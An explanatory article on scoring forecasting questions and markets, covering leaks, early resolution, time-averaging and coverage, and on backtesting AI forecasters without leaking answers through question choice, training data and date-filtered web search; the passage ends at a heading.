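### Moving the close to the moment of a leak

A more careful organiser might move the closing time back only if there is a leak. Suppose an engineer at D tells friends the launch date on 3 June, D releases M on 10 June, and the organiser then discovers the leak. Moving the closing time back to the moment of the leak seems fair, since no forecast made before 3 June used the leaked information.

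But this is the same rule as before, with k, the number of days, equal to the leak's lead time. An outsider who forecast on 5 June loses that forecast because M was about to come out. If D had not been about to release M, no launch date would have leaked, and the forecast would have counted. With a 1% daily chance, 30 days left and a leak before every release, the best report depends on the lead time as follows.

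| Lead time of the leak | Best report when the true probability is 26.0% |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 26.0% |
| 1 day | 25.3% |
| 7 days | 20.6% |
| 21 days | 8.6% |

When the lead time is short, the error is roughly the lead time in days multiplied by the daily chance of the event. A leak two hours before a launch shifts the best report by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to matter. A leak three weeks before shifts it enough to matter, and employees who plan a launch may know the date at least that far ahead.

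The table's figures are for the case where every release leaks. If only half leak seven days ahead, the best report is 23.4% instead of 20.6%. Organisers who expect leaks to be rare can therefore move the close back further, although they may not know how rare leaks are.

All this applies to leaks that outsiders couldn't see at the time. If the leak is public and the organiser closes the question immediately, the rule is proper, because forecasters know that no leak has happened while the question is still open. If every release leaks publicly seven days ahead, a question that is still open means that M won't come out this week, and the honest probability is 20.6%. An organiser who finds a private leak afterwards has to weigh the distortion from moving the closing time back against other remedies, such as annulling the question.

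### Dividing by the days a question was open

An organiser makes the opposite mistake by ending scoring at the event but averaging the score over only the days the question was open. This seems fairer than truncation because someone who was right on all ten days that a question was open gets full credit.

Suppose a question is scheduled to stay open for two days. The event has a 25% chance of happening at the end of day one, a 25% chance at the end of day two, and a 50% chance of not happening. On day one, the honest forecast is 50%.

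If the event happens on day one, that day's forecast is the whole score. Otherwise it is half the score, because day two counts as well. The weighted chance of Yes is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × ½ = 0.375, and the weighted chance of No is 0.5 × ½ = 0.25. The best report on day one is therefore

$$\frac{0.375}{0.375 + 0.25} = 60\%$$

With truncation, the day-one forecast would be half the score in every case, and the best report would be 50%.

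Metaculus uses the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" to illustrate the problem. The question can resolve Yes at any time but No only in 2030. Without truncation, a forecaster could say nearly 100% at the start, when only a Yes can end the question, and lower the forecast later.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, had this fault. The site multiplied each forecaster's time-averaged Brier score by their participation rate, the share of the question's life during which they had a forecast standing. When a question resolved early, the site calculated that share from the shortened life. Someone who had forecast for the first 10 days of a 100-day question was credited with 100% participation, instead of 10%, if it resolved on day 10.

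In the paper's main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. The early forecast is the whole score if the answer is Yes but only 2/52 of it if the answer is No. The best report is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{52}} = 74\%$$

so a forecaster who believes 10% should say 74%. Sempere and Lawsen also consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They give the best report as 99.86%, but this is an arithmetic slip, and the correct figure is about 88%. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best report can get as close to 100% as you like if the first period is short enough compared with the whole question.

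Most questions are less extreme. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 75% at the start. This lowers the expected score from 0.168 to 0.15, where lower is better. When the chance is a steady 25% a day over several days, exaggerating improves the score by only about 6%. Sempere and Lawsen show one real question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's forecast was too high at the beginning, as the theory predicts. They don't think forecasters exaggerated deliberately, and with only one question, the high forecast could have been an ordinary mistake.

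The fault also matters for research on how to combine forecasts. Good Judgment's research team won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, partly by extremizing, which means pushing the crowd's average closer to 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a flawed scoring rule can reward this even when it makes the forecasts less accurate. They guess that the effect on the published findings is small, and note that Good Judgment reported beating other teams by 35% to 72%, so an unearned advantage of 10% or 20% wouldn't have changed the winner.

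Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem. It had raised the flaw with IARPA during the tournament, but other participants voted not to fix it. It also said the in-house platform used by its superforecasters had a proper rule.

The platform can fix this by dividing the accumulated score by the time the question was scheduled to be open, rather than the time it was actually open. Metaculus was already doing this in 2021, according to Sempere and Lawsen.

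It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its public rule since then. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the platform, explained in a forum comment posted as BenRoesch that forecasters accumulate points each day relative to the crowd, but the comment didn't cover questions that resolve early. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which used a platform built by the same company, ranked people by relative Brier score until it shut down. Comparing people with the crowd doesn't fix the fault, because a forecaster can't control the crowd's score and so has the same reason to exaggerate. Anyone relying on a ranking from one of these platforms should find a question that resolved early and check which number of days the platform divided by.

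### Asking for a date

An organiser can avoid part of the problem by asking when M will come out instead of whether it will come out by a deadline. The forecaster gives a probability F(s) that M will be out by each date s. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, work out how to score such forecasts when the organiser stops watching at a fixed horizon τ. If M comes out at time t, one suitable score is

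$$\int_0^{\tau} \left(\mathbf{1}\{t \le s\} - F(s)\right)^2 ds$$

where the first term in the brackets is 1 if M is out by date s and 0 if not. This is the Brier score for "Will M be out by s?" added up over every date up to the horizon. It works even if M never comes out, because the organiser only needs to know that the release didn't happen by τ.

This helps against leaks because a single forecast can cover the whole period. The organiser could collect everyone's forecasts on 1 May, before D's launch staff learn the date, and score them over all of May and June without accepting any updates. The scores then don't measure how well forecasters update on news. The organiser also has to fix the horizon in advance, because moving it after seeing the release date loses the guarantee. Forecasters should supply a full set of probabilities or a median date, since Taggart and colleagues prove that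 no comparable score exists for an average date.

### What will the next model score?

The release date carries information about the answer to the question "What will D's next model score on benchmark B?" A later release usually means a higher score, because D has had more time to improve the model. This question therefore differs from the rocket question, even though both ask about the result of an event whose date is unknown, and closing just before the event seems natural in both cases.

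Suppose the question is whether the next model will score above 70% on B. D will release it after either 30 or 90 days, with equal probability. The model has a 30% chance of passing 70% if it comes out early and an 80% chance if it comes out late, so the honest forecast is 55%.

If the organiser averages over only the days the question was open, the first day's forecast gets a weight of 1/30 after an early release and 1/90 after a late one. The early release counts three times as much, so the best report on day one is (3 × 30% + 80%) / 4, or 42.5%. The same fault pushed the best report up on the two-day question, but it pushes it down here because No is now more likely when the question ends early.

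Moving the close back by seven days, by contrast, can give forecasters a reason to report something other than their honest forecast. On day 25, the model could still come out on day 30 or day 90, and the honest forecast is still 55%. If it comes out on day 30, the organiser will discard all forecasts made after day 23. The day-25 forecast therefore counts only if the model comes out on day 90, so the best report is 80%.

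The organiser might be able to use the rocket rule if D has already finished the model and only the launch date is undecided. The score would then hardly depend on the date, and the organiser could announce that the closing time will be moved back to before D's staff start testing the model on B. Moving it back a long way would do no harm. But D may hold back a model that scores badly and keep working on it, which would make the date depend on the score again. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this is happening.

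A better question would be "What is the highest score on B of any model that D has released by 30 September?" This always resolves on the same date, so the organiser can fix the closing time in advance and give every day the same weight. If D releases a model early, people will change their forecasts, but their earlier forecasts will still count for the same amount. If the organiser needs to know about the *next* model, the question can keep a fixed scheduled close and use truncation when the score becomes public. That question should also specify what happens if D releases nothing by the scheduled close. If the organiser plans to annul it in that case, forecasters should know that they are predicting the score assuming D releases a model in time.

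## Scoring forecasts that were changed late

Setting a fixed closing time and weighting every day equally also limits what a forecaster can gain from a late tip. How much depends on which forecasts the organiser scores and how the organiser treats days when a forecaster had no forecast.

Suppose a question is open for ten days, closes on schedule and resolves Yes. Forecaster A says 70% throughout. Forecaster B says 50% for nine days, gets a tip from an insider on day ten and moves to 99%. In a second version of this example, B makes no forecast until the tip arrives. The rest of the crowd says 60% every day. The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better.

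| Scoring rule | A | B, at 50% until the tip | B, absent until the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last forecast only | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.0001 |
| Average over all days, gaps filled with 50% | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Average over all days, gaps filled with the crowd's 60% | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.144 |
| Forecast standing at the end of day one | 0.09 | 0.25 | No score |

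### The last forecast and the average

If only the last forecast counts, B wins easily, and A gets no credit for having been closer to the truth for nine days. If the score is averaged over all ten days, B scores (9 × 0.25 + 0.0001) / 10, or about 0.225, and loses.

Averaging reduces the benefit of a tip but doesn't remove it. Each day that B's forecast stays at 99% lowers B's average score by about 0.025. If the tip arrives after four days, B scores 0.100 and loses to A, but if it arrives after three days, B scores 0.075 and wins. Averaging therefore protects well against a leak just before an announcement but poorly against an employee who has known the launch date for weeks.

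Metaculus has tried several mixtures. Eight days after switching to time-averaging in October 2016, it put about a third of the weight back on each person's last forecast (*Importance of final predictions restored*, 2016). Metaculus explained that the switch had made the site less fun, and that the crowd's forecast at closing time was probably the most useful information the site produced. With Brier scores, this mixture would give B about 0.150. B would still lose to A, but the tip would improve B's score by 0.100 instead of 0.025.

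The extra weight later became the 50% closing bonus, which again made up a third of the total. In April 2022, Metaculus announced in *Discontinuing the Final Forecast Bonus* (christian, 2022) that it would end the bonus. After feedback from users, Metaculus had concluded that the bonus did more harm than good, and that scoring without it would be more consistent and better reward accuracy over a question's whole life.

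The bonus had applied only to questions that closed before they resolved. If a question asked whether developer D would release model M by a deadline, an early release resolved it Yes before it closed, and nobody got the bonus. On deadline questions, a forecast left standing therefore tended to count for more when the answer was No, which gave forecasters a reason to forecast lower probabilities than they believed.

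### Days without a forecast

Metaculus calls the participation rate "coverage", meaning the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster has an active forecast. A has 100% coverage, and B has 10% if B makes no forecast until the tip. Averaging scores over only the days with a forecast ignores this difference, so B can wait for the answer and finish with an almost perfect score.

An organiser can fix this by measuring how much each forecaster improved on a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, and multiplying that improvement by coverage, so that higher scores are better. A gets 0.16 × 100%, or 0.16. B, who was absent for nine days, gets 0.2499 × 10%, or about 0.025. Filling those nine days with 50% forecasts gives the same result. Multiplying the raw Brier score by coverage would make the problem worse, because B's low coverage would push the score closer to zero, which is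 a perfect score. Coverage also has to be a share of the question's scheduled length, for the same reasons that apply to questions that resolve early.

Many researchers fill the gaps with the crowd's score instead. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), for example, describes a tournament that gave people the median score of the other forecasters in their group for each day before their first forecast. This is more lenient toward people who join late for innocent reasons, but it lets them benefit from the crowd's work. Suppose public news on day six moves the crowd from 60% to 90%. B, who forecasts only on the last day, is then scored at 60% for five days, 90% for four and 99% for one. B's average of 0.084 beats A's 0.09. It is reasonable for A to lose some ground for ignoring the news, but B gets credit for an update that the crowd made.

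In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a similar method, which treats people as having forecast the crowd's median until they make their own forecast. They acknowledge that it doesn't reward the people who forecast first.

### Does averaging measure foresight?

*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against the plain average in research on forecasting skill. Forecasting usually gets easier as information accumulates, so people can improve their scores by starting late. Of the 22 studies in the paper's review, 19 used an average that ignores the days before a person's first forecast, including the research that first identified superforecasters. The other three gave people the crowd's average score for those days, which still rewards them for waiting until they know more than the crowd.

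Schuler and colleagues would fill the gaps with 50% and give later days more weight. They argue that an error is less excusable when the question has become easier, and that someone who is right early but wrong later was probably lucky at the start. Their preferred rule, which they prove is strictly proper, gives day one a weight of 1, day two a weight of 2 and so on.

The researchers tested the rules on simulated tournaments in which they knew each forecaster's true skill. Every rule that accounted for timing tracked skill better on average than the plain average. But the simulation assumed that skilled forecasters delay less. When the researchers removed the links between skill and other traits, including delay, their time-weighted rules lost their advantage. The result therefore depends on the assumption that late starters are usually less skilled.

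They also rescored 9,694 people's forecasts on 498 questions from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. On a measure similar to a correlation, scores from the plain average agreed with scores from the other rules at only 0.63 to 0.69, while the other rules' scores agreed with one another at 0.94 or more. Training in probability and working in teams were associated with better scores under the plain average but had no clear association with scores under any other rule. Findings about what makes people better forecasters can therefore depend on how researchers treat the empty days.

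The extra weight on later days is harder to justify when leaks are likely. In the ten-day example, it raises the value of the day-ten tip from 0.025 to about 0.045 and lets B beat A with a tip that arrives after five days instead of three. Schuler and colleagues recommend the extra weight partly because it gave teams of superforecasters the largest advantage. This is weak evidence, since the superforecasters had earned their status through earlier scores. In the same data, filling gaps with 50% and weighting all days equally agreed with the recommended rule at 0.99. An organiser worried about leaks can probably use equal weights and lose very little.

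### Comparing forecasters at the same moment

Another approach is to score each forecaster against the others on the same day. If public news moves everyone to 95%, nobody gains an advantage by reading it, except that someone who reads it an hour earlier gains for that hour.

A private tip still improves a forecaster's score against the crowd, because the others haven't heard it. In the example, the crowd's 60% scores 0.16, so A beats the crowd by 0.07 every day. If B forecasts from day one, B loses to the crowd by 0.09 on each of the first nine days and beats it by 0.16 on the last, averaging 0.065 worse. If B makes no forecast until the tip and gets zero for the missing days, which has the same effect as filling them with the crowd's score, B averages 0.016 better than the crowd. A still wins, but B does better by staying silent for nine days than by giving an honest 50%.

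Relative scoring also discourages people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster told them it was better not to share, especially in tournaments with prizes. Low comment rates may also have other causes, such as lack of time. If forecasters keep public news to themselves, the crowd updates more slowly, and those who found the news first keep their advantage longer.

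Forecasters can also profit from others' information by copying their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen note that on Good Judgment Open, where participants can see one another's forecasts, an unexplained 100% from someone with a good record can suggest private information. One insider's information usually shows much less in the median forecast, but copying the median is still profitable. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot that copied the median would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money.

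Metaculus responded by hiding the crowd's median forecast for a period at the start of each tournament question. It also let organisers count coverage only during that period, so that a bot that waited for the median to appear would win nothing. A bot could still forecast 50% while the median was hidden and copy the median afterwards. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of the time each question was open would have put this bot in the bottom half.

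Hiding the crowd's forecast early on makes people do their own work, but it doesn't address tips that arrive later. Metaculus could hide the forecast until the question closes, but it also wants to give the public an accurate forecast before then. Hiding the forecast also matters for AI forecasters, since they can copy human forecasts.

### Scoring on a fixed date

If the organiser scores only the forecasts standing at a time announced in advance, later leaks can't affect the ranking. B's tip on day ten can't improve B's rank if the organiser takes a snapshot at the end of day one. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* used a snapshot at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 17 January to determine the rankings and divide $10,000 in prizes. People could keep updating all year, but later forecasts counted only towards Metaculus's ordinary leaderboards.

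Scoring a single forecast from a set time also helps people with good judgement but little time. *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023), which explains Metaculus's choices, acknowledges that time-averaging can give people poor scores because they forgot to update, not because they judged badly. It suggests ranking people by their last forecast before the hidden period ends, or by the one standing when 10% of the question's lifetime has passed. Metaculus kept time-averaging for its main scores to encourage people to update, but it also offers a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one specified time, normally when the crowd's forecast is revealed.

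Freezing forecasts early leaves out later public news. On the earlier question about who will lead leaderboard L on 30 June, outsiders give D a 48% chance on 1 May. Once D releases M on 10 June, everyone can see that the chance is about 80%. Someone who still relies on the May forecast then has an expected Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.16 for someone who uses the new information. The May snapshot also doesn't show which forecasters would have noticed the release.

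The contest avoids part of this problem by continuing to collect updates, but people have less reason to make them after the prizes are settled. An organiser who needs good forecasts in June could announce a second snapshot for mid-June and award some of the prize money based on it. That would reward people for using the news about M, though it would also reward anyone who received a leak between the two snapshots.

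### When to read a market price

Researchers who score a market also have to decide which of its many prices to treat as the forecast. If they count back from the formal resolution, they may pick a price set after the answer became public.

Suppose two markets both price M's release at 70 cents until D releases M at noon on 10 June. One market resolves at six that evening and the other at noon on 12 June. A researcher who reads each price one day before resolution gets 70 cents from the first market and perhaps 99 cents from the second. Their Brier scores are then 0.09 and 0.0001, although their prices were the same until the release. Reading both prices at noon on 9 June, one day before the release, gives both markets a score of 0.09.

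Lead time matters even while the outcome is unknown. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) examined markets on three North American sports leagues and found that the match between prices and results changed systematically as settlement approached. A single calibration curve that mixes prices from different lead times can hide this change. The same problem affects crowd forecasts. In a discussion of *exploring metaculus community predictions*, a reader asked why Metaculus showed its crowd's accuracy at "resolve time" by default rather than at "all times", the measure preferred in the analysis.

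Anyone comparing an AI forecaster with a market should record both forecasts at the same moment. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,367 events on Kalshi, most of them in sports. Several leading models of the time beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market became more accurate as resolution approached because it absorbed breaking news faster. Comparing a model's forecast from a week earlier with the final price would mostly measure the effect of that week's news.

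Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts made in the last three hours before resolution, since these depend more on access to fresh information than on reasoning. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. If a platform resolves slowly, the answer may be known more than three hours before resolution, and some forecasts made after that point would still be counted. *Hindcast* (2026), another test of AI forecasters, sets its forecast date to the day before each market closes. This avoids leaked answers only if the market closes within a day of the answer becoming public.

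Sampling prices a fixed time before the event works well for elections and other events with a known date, but it fails for a question such as "Will D release M by 30 June?" Suppose a researcher uses the price one day before the release if there is one, and one day before the deadline if there isn't. If the chance of release is 1% each day, the price in an accurate market would be 1 cent on the day before the deadline and higher on every earlier day. Every sampled price above 1 cent would then come from a question that resolved Yes, so the market would appear to have priced Yes far too low. The researcher should instead choose calendar dates in advance, such as every Monday, and use the price on each date only if M is not yet out.

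## Testing AI forecasters on past events without showing them the future

A market's prices from last spring are on record, and later events can't change them. A new AI forecaster has no such record, so a researcher who wants to compare it with the market must either ask it about last spring now, which is called a backtest, or give it new questions and wait for them to resolve. Developers often choose the backtest because they need many resolved questions. Suppose every event in a set of questions has a true probability of 70%, and one version of a forecaster says 70% each time while another says 60%. The better version's expected Brier score is lower by only 0.01, and a gap that small becomes statistically significant only after about 320 independent questions. With live questions, the developer would have to wait for that many to resolve after each change to the system.

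The answers to old questions already exist, however, and they can reach the forecaster even when the researcher tries to hide them.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She had died by 2025, so the answer was No. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work this out without knowing anything about her health, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could not have resolved Yes before then.

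Launch questions have the same problem. A question on whether developer D will release model M by the end of 2026 can be in a set of questions resolved by September only if M is already out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had resolved early, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 10% of the questions in another dataset, PROPHET, were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already resolved. If a forecaster would otherwise average 0.21, being able to infer a tenth of the answers this way improves the average by about 0.02. That is almost as large as the gap between superforecasters and the public in ForecastBench's early results.

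Researchers can prevent this by using only questions that could have resolved either way by the date of the test. They would have to wait until January 2027 to use the question about M, even if D released M in March 2026. The rule mostly removes questions with distant deadlines.

Researchers can also bias a test by using the outcomes to choose its questions. *Hindcast* replays Polymarket questions and lets AI forecasters search a saved collection of Reddit posts. For each market, a language model scored how well the earlier posts supported the outcome that later occurred, and the researchers kept only markets with strong support. This probably left out many markets where Reddit users confidently expected the wrong result. Searching the posts improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models in *Hindcast*, but the benefit would probably be smaller on questions not selected this way.

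Other researchers use a language model to write thousands of questions cheaply from later news articles. But news articles mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless a body had been found there, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is Yes.

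To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on part of that dataset and gave it no articles to read. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, and up to 80% of the questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. On Metaculus and Manifold questions, which people write before the events, it got only 55% and 59% right, where guessing gets 50%.

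In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 745,000 questions from news articles and a second model select the best ones. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, although the instructions had forbidden this. Rewriting or rejecting questions fixed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest. An exact search can't catch hints in different words, though, or correct the bias towards events that made the news.

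Writing the questions before the outcomes exist avoids both problems. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in September and October 2025 about events due by the end of that year. About 29% resolved Yes, close to the usual share on Metaculus.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, try to get similar protection after the fact. Their software finds events in calendars, news and markets from before a chosen past date. For a question about economic growth, for example, a fixed rule sets the threshold from figures published before that date. This is a sensible precaution, but the outcomes were already visible when some of the 287 questions in the first release were written.

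### What the model learned in training

A well-chosen question is still useless if the model's training data contained the answer. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. Paleka and colleagues note that the cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, while user feedback collected later adds some newer information. Some developers don't publish a cutoff. When Chandak and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models, which have no official cutoff, for their cutoff date, the answers were inconsistent, most often October 2023 or June 2024.

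Paleka and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. At first it reported no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. They could not confirm a leak, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

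A model's release date is a safer boundary than its stated training cutoff. If the developer doesn't retrain the model after release, its training can't have included later events. Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3's release in April 2025 as their boundary and tested on questions from May to August. Later information can still reach a model through text that the developer adds to every conversation. Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

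The main drawback of using the release date is that a new model has almost no questions to answer. Paleka and colleagues show that stated cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, and developers replace models faster, so even researchers who trust the cutoff have less time to collect questions. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, estimates that a few months of backtesting is feasible. Going back a year or more would mean using an older and much weaker model.

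To test on older events, some researchers tell the model to ignore everything it knows about events after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 470 resolved Metaculus questions. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on questions that resolved before and after their training cutoffs. The instruction failed by this test, but the older questions might simply have been easier.

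Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, avoid that problem by changing only the date. In their example, they tell a model to use no knowledge from after May 2002, apart from three figures for US interest rates, growth and inflation. They give today's date as 15 May 2005 and ask for the interest rate a year later. They then repeat the prompt with the same figures but a date in February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, its forecasts over many runs should have the same distribution for both dates. If the distributions differ, the model may be using what it learned about 2005 and 2006.

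In one run, the model Kimi-K2 correctly forecast an interest rate of 5.0% for May 2006. Its explanation relied on how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s. One correct forecast could be luck, and the explanation isn't enough to tell whether the model also used later knowledge.

All three models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested failed this test and a second one, in which the prompt allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. Failing doesn't prove a leak, since a model might react to the year 2030 for some unrelated reason or confuse the two dates in the prompt. As a partial check, the researchers compared forecasts for different future dates and generally found smaller differences. A model could also pass despite a leak if later knowledge affected both forecasts equally.

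The most thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the test period. *Hindcast* lists two examples from 2026: DatedGPT, a set of models trained on text from successive years, and Talkie, a model trained on text from before the 1930s. Researchers can test such models on decades of later events. But training is expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev note that the year-by-year models they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. Results from these smaller models are therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model forecasts. The method also depends on correct dates for the training text, and dates on web pages are often wrong.

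### What a search brings back

Most AI forecasters search the web for recent news. In a backtest, researchers often use a search engine's date filter, such as Google's "before:" command, to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of these filters.

The researchers took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and set the date filter to the day each question had opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches per question, and the researchers collected about 100 pages per question from Google. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. Another language model then graded more than 73,000 pages from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (directly revealed the answer). On a sample of 134 pages, its grades matched those of human reviewers 76% of the time, and most disagreements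 were between neighbouring grades.

| Share of questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major later information (grade 3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself (grade 4) | 41% | 55% |

Search results revealed later information in several ways. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database that was published in 2017 but updated until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal an answer. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, a forecaster can tell that there was no war by 2024.

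El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaked pages helped. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Without any pages, a language model's Brier score was 0.244. It was 0.242 when the model read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with major leaks. Clean pages barely improved the forecasts in this experiment, so a developer comparing the forecaster with and without search would have credited search for a gain that came from leaked answers.

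The researchers chose these 93 questions because they had leaks, so the effect on a typical set of questions would be smaller. If leaked pages helped by the same amount on the 41% of questions where Google revealed the answer, and not at all on the rest, the average score would improve by about 0.055. This estimate may be too high, because in practice a forecaster would find the leaked pages among dozens of clean ones.

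Searches can leak severely even for events that are only weeks old, though recent questions seem safer than older ones. The share of Google's pages with later information fell from 46% for questions from 2021 to 27% for those from 2025. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results for open market questions in September 2026, then repeated the searches for 60 of the questions after they had resolved. Even with date filters, the later results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% of questions with the search service Serper, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. A language model scored 0.224 with the saved Tavily results, 0.137 with Tavily's later filtered results and 0.080 with Exa's.

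A stricter filter that dropped every undated page would also remove much of the legitimate evidence, since only 37% of the documents in ForecastGym had a date. It would still let through pages where a website had replaced a sports preview with the final score at the same address.

Leaks through ranking are harder to detect, because every page in the results can predate the cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got pages about US politics near the top, although that date became politically important only in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. An AI forecaster could take such results as a hint about what would become important. These examples suggest a leak but don't prove one, because nobody can rerun the searches on the search engine as it was before the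 cutoff dates.

### Saving the evidence in advance

Researchers can keep later edits out of a test by saving pages while the question is still open. FutureSearch typically saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question, and its forecasters later search only this archive. But Wang and colleagues explain that the company's search tool ranks the saved pages in the order Google gives them today, so a page that became important because of later events can still rise to the top.

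Wang and colleagues built an archive of old versions of Wikipedia articles and about 20 million news pages that a web crawler had captured before 1 July 2026, the date from which the AI agents had to forecast. The archive has its own ranking, which depends only on the archived text, so later events can't affect it.

Live web search reaches pages outside the archive. A language model reviews each page and withholds it if it contains information from after the forecast date or if the timing is unclear. The model is not given the question or the answer, because a filter given the answer can bias the test. An earlier system, Agentic Time Machine, used such a filter, which hid a genuine forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the result.

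The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14, or 0.5%, that had passed the first review but contained later information. At that rate, an agent that received 100 pages would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one with a leak, though the leak might be unrelated to the question.

Tao and colleagues instead saved the results of four search services every two days, in the order the services returned them. This protects against later edits and changes in ranking, but an agent can't run new searches. An agent's score also depends heavily on which service's results it reads. Changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models in the main comparison differed by only 0.027 when they read the same results.

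The two tests differ on how AI compares with markets. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the best three agents did slightly better than the market price on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. In ForecastGym, every model did worse than the market, which scored 0.176 against 0.208 for the best model (lower is better). Leaks that got past the reviewer could explain part of the difference. But the tests used different models and questions, and 54 questions are too few to show a small advantage.

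Each safeguard leaves some routes open, so a backtest needs several of them.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only questions that could have resolved either way by the test date | Working out the answer from the choice of questions | Answers in training data or search results |
| Only events after the model's release | Answers in training data | Search leaks; leaves few questions for a new model |
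| Frozen web archive | Later edits to pages | Ranking by a current search engine; useful pages that nobody saved |
| Replayed markets with saved posts, as in *Hindcast* | Later posts | Answers in training data; choice of markets by outcome |
| Fake-date test | Trusting a model that doesn't ignore later events | Leaks that affect both forecasts equally |
| Model trained only on old text | Answers in training data | The abilities of leading models; text with the wrong date |

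Suppose a model came out on 1 September. A researcher could write questions that month with deadlines in October and November, save search results on 30 September, and run the backtest in December. The first results take as long as in a live test, but the researcher can then try hundreds of prompts and research methods on the same questions and saved pages without waiting again. The questions and pages are also safe to use with any other model that came out before October.

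Bosse and colleagues used a similar design. They saved their research in October 2025 and later gave it to a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, along with a false date. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, of the main models they compared. But Google released it near the end of the year, when some of the questions had probably resolved, so its release date can't rule out that it had learned a few of the answers.

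### Copying human forecasts

A model can also do well without seeing the answer if it finds a good human forecast. Traders on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could have seen those odds in its training data or found them in a search. If it repeats the market price, it will match the market's accuracy without showing any forecasting skill.

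Evaluators can hide market prices so that forecasters can't copy them. Wang and colleagues block known prediction-market sites, and Tao and colleagues hide any search result that shows the question's own price. But the price of a closely related question can be almost as useful. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster the price and measuring how much each one improves on it, so a forecaster that only copies the price shows no improvement. This suits users who can look up the price themselves and only need a model that improves on it.

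### ForecastBench

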